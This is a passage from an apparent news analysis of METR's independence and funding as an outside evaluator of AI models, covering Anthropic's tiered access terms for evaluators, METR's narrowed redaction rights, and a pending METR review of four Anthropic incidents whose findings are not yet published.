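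Money could also influence METR. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, but its research depends on the access and free use of models that AI companies give it, so it might hesitate to offend a company that could withdraw them. It is somewhat reassuring that METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and still received much wider access in the autumn.

Anthropic has changed its terms for future reviews. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of outside evaluator. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Groups at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only group at the highest level. Six of its researchers have company laptops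 and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications at this level. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can describe in general terms what it removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. The November assessment began before this arrangement and was subject to Anthropic's older, broader right to redact.

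METR's investigation of the four Anthropic incidents should show how much an outside group can tell the public about transcripts the company has not released. The agreement also covers transcripts from outside the incident period. It was to run for eight weeks from September and could be extended. As of late November, METR does not appear to have published its findings.
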